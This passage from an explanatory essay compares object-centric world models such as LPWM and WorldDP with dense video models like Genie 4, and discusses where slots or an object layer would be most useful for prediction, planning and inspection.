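Daniel and colleagues introduced the Latent Particle World Model (LPWM) to take object-centric prediction beyond simple scenes. They describe it as the first self-supervised object-centric world model that can train end to end on complex real-world video. Like DLPWM, it represents a scene as particles. Six of the numbers in each particle have fixed meanings, including two for position and one for depth, and a separate particle describes the background.

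The decoder draws a small picture for each particle, places it at the particle's position and uses depth to decide what covers what. A ball behind a box can therefore keep its own particle, with a greater depth than the box's. Unlike an ordinary slot, a particle also has two numbers meant to hold its position, so an auditor would know in advance which numbers to check.

Many slot models learn to divide the scene first and train a predictor afterwards, as SlotFormer does. LPWM trains both together. Its loss adds the error in reconstructing each frame to a penalty,

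Σₜ KL(q(zᵗ | xₜ) ‖ p(zᵗ | earlier z)),

where q is what the encoder infers about the particles from frame xₜ, p is what the predictor expected from earlier particles, and KL measures how far the two probability distributions differ. If the encoder described a steadily rolling ball in an erratic way, the predictor would do badly and the penalty would rise. Training therefore pushes the encoder towards descriptions that are easy to predict.

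Video without recorded actions poses another problem, because the first frames do not determine what happens next, such as whether a game character jumps or stands still. Models such as the first Genie handle this with a latent action, a learned code for the unexplained change between two frames, but they use one code for the whole frame. If five characters can each do three things, that code has to distinguish 3⁵ = 243 combinations. LPWM gives each particle its own latent action, so it has to distinguish only three possibilities for each character. The count is only an illustration, because LPWM's latent actions are continuous, but the benefit is the same one Greff and colleagues saw in separate features. LPWM also learns to sample these actions, so it can generate several different futures from the same start.

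LPWM starts each particle from a patch of the image. An earlier model, DDLP, selected a subset of particles in every frame and then had to track them. LPWM avoids tracking by keeping all the particles until the decoder, which can drop unneeded ones, so the predictor has to process even the particles that show nothing of interest. With 64 particles and a background, for example, there would be 4,225 pairs per frame, about a sixteenth of the number for 256 patches but 86 times the number for seven slots. It is also unclear whether a single particle follows a ball all the way across the frame, since each particle's identity depends on the patch it came from. Greff and colleagues made a similar objection to spatial slots.

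Daniel and colleagues report that LPWM predicts video better than other object-centric models on several real and simulated datasets, and they used it for imitation learning in two environments with many objects. LPWM accepts actions, text or an image of the goal as input, and no slot model in their comparison accepts both actions and text. These results show that object-centric models can handle richer video than before. However, the comparison includes only object-centric models, so it does not show whether LPWM matches Cosmos or Genie. The slot results on real video are also modest, since SlotContrast's YouTube clips had at most 76 frames.

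Neither line of research includes scaling curves that compare how quickly object-centric and dense models improve with more data and parameters when trained on the same video. This comparison matters because a slot model could perform worse at every size tested so far and still be closing the gap as it scales.

### An object layer on top of a dense model

Developers may never have to choose between emergent object representations and explicit slots. A dense model could process the video, and a layer that lists objects could handle tasks that need a list, though where developers put that layer matters a great deal.

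Goswami and colleagues put it between the encoder and the predictor. Yann LeCun, who proposed the joint-embedding approach behind V-JEPA, is one of the authors. Their system, WorldDP, plans for one object at a time:

1. It sets a goal for one object, such as the place where a cube should end up.
2. It uses the slot predictor to search for actions that bring the object there, with a cost that also takes contact between the robot and an object into account.
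3. It passes the predicted states along the best path as subgoals to a separate policy, which produces the robot's detailed movements.
4. It takes a new image and moves on to the next object.

If three cubes can each move in ten ways, planning their moves together means comparing 1,000 combinations, while planning for one cube at a time means comparing only 30 moves. This saving comes from representing the cubes as separate objects, not merely from using few vectors. But the cubes may get in each other's way. If the second cube occupies the first one's destination, a planner that considers only the first may find no good plan. Goswami and colleagues report that WorldDP outperformed existing world models and policies on several multi-stage tasks. WorldDP also uses a different search method and a trained contact detector, so this result doesn't show how much the slots contributed.

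If the predictor receives only slots and the encoder merges a cube with the robot, the predictor cannot recover the cube, because it never receives the patches. Alternatively, a separate object layer can read objects from a dense predictor's state or its predicted frames. Mistakes in that layer do not damage the prediction, but the layer may list objects that the predictor ignores. That may be acceptable for a warning system that checks whether predicted frames show an arm touching a cup, but an audit of why the model predicted the contact also needs interventions showing that the prediction depends on the listed variables.

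Google has already combined Genie 4 with a planner that names things in words. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan with several steps in a robotics demonstration, and Genie 4 received the steps as text captions while it rendered the scene. In ordinary use, Gemini 3.8 Flash checks the frames to see whether each step has happened, according to Popular AI. This gives the system a record, outside the video model, of what should happen. However, a caption that mentions a cup does not determine the cup's position or appearance, and objects still drift despite Gemini's help.

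A game engine stores whether a door is locked and keeps that fact until something changes it, as Popular AI notes. A future system could store objects in a similar way and make the dense model draw each frame to match. It would then need rules for new objects, objects that break apart, and mismatches between the stored objects and the video, which would bring back many of the difficulties of choosing slots.

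### Which approach suits which use

Dense models are much more likely to stay ahead for general simulators that have to handle crowds, cloth and water. They can train on almost any video, and slots stop saving computation in the most crowded scenes. As a rough guess, the leading general simulator in 2028 has about a one in ten chance of reserving a vector for each object throughout its predictor. An object-centric model that improved faster than a dense one on the same varied video would raise that estimate, even if it started out worse.

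Dense models also suit robot policies that act without a long search, because a more efficient predictor saves little compute when it runs only once per action. Slots could still be useful if they reduced the number of demonstrations a robot needs. NVIDIA's comparison with vision-language models does not test this. A fair test would compare a slot-based policy with a dense policy, using the same pretrained encoder and demonstrations for both.

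The case for slots is strongest when a robot searches through many futures in a familiar workspace with a few solid objects, and there slots, or a hybrid like WorldDP, have a good chance of becoming the normal choice. The deciding experiment would give both kinds of planner equal time and include a third that uses as many vectors as the slot planner but doesn't divide them by object. If the third planner did as well as the slot planner, developers would have a reason to compress the scene but not to use slots.

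For inspection, an object layer on a dense model is the likelier outcome, mainly because auditors will have to work with the models that companies build. This approach would become less attractive if edits made through the layer stopped changing predictions reliably as models grew. Longer tests of object permanence would help show how much the layer has to do. Popular AI suggests placing an object behind a wall, moving away and returning to check its location and identity, and counting failures over many runs. If larger dense models passed these tests without help, the layer would only have to make their objects readable. If models kept failing at every size, the layer would also have to store the objects and feed them back into the prediction, making the dense model depend on something much like slots.
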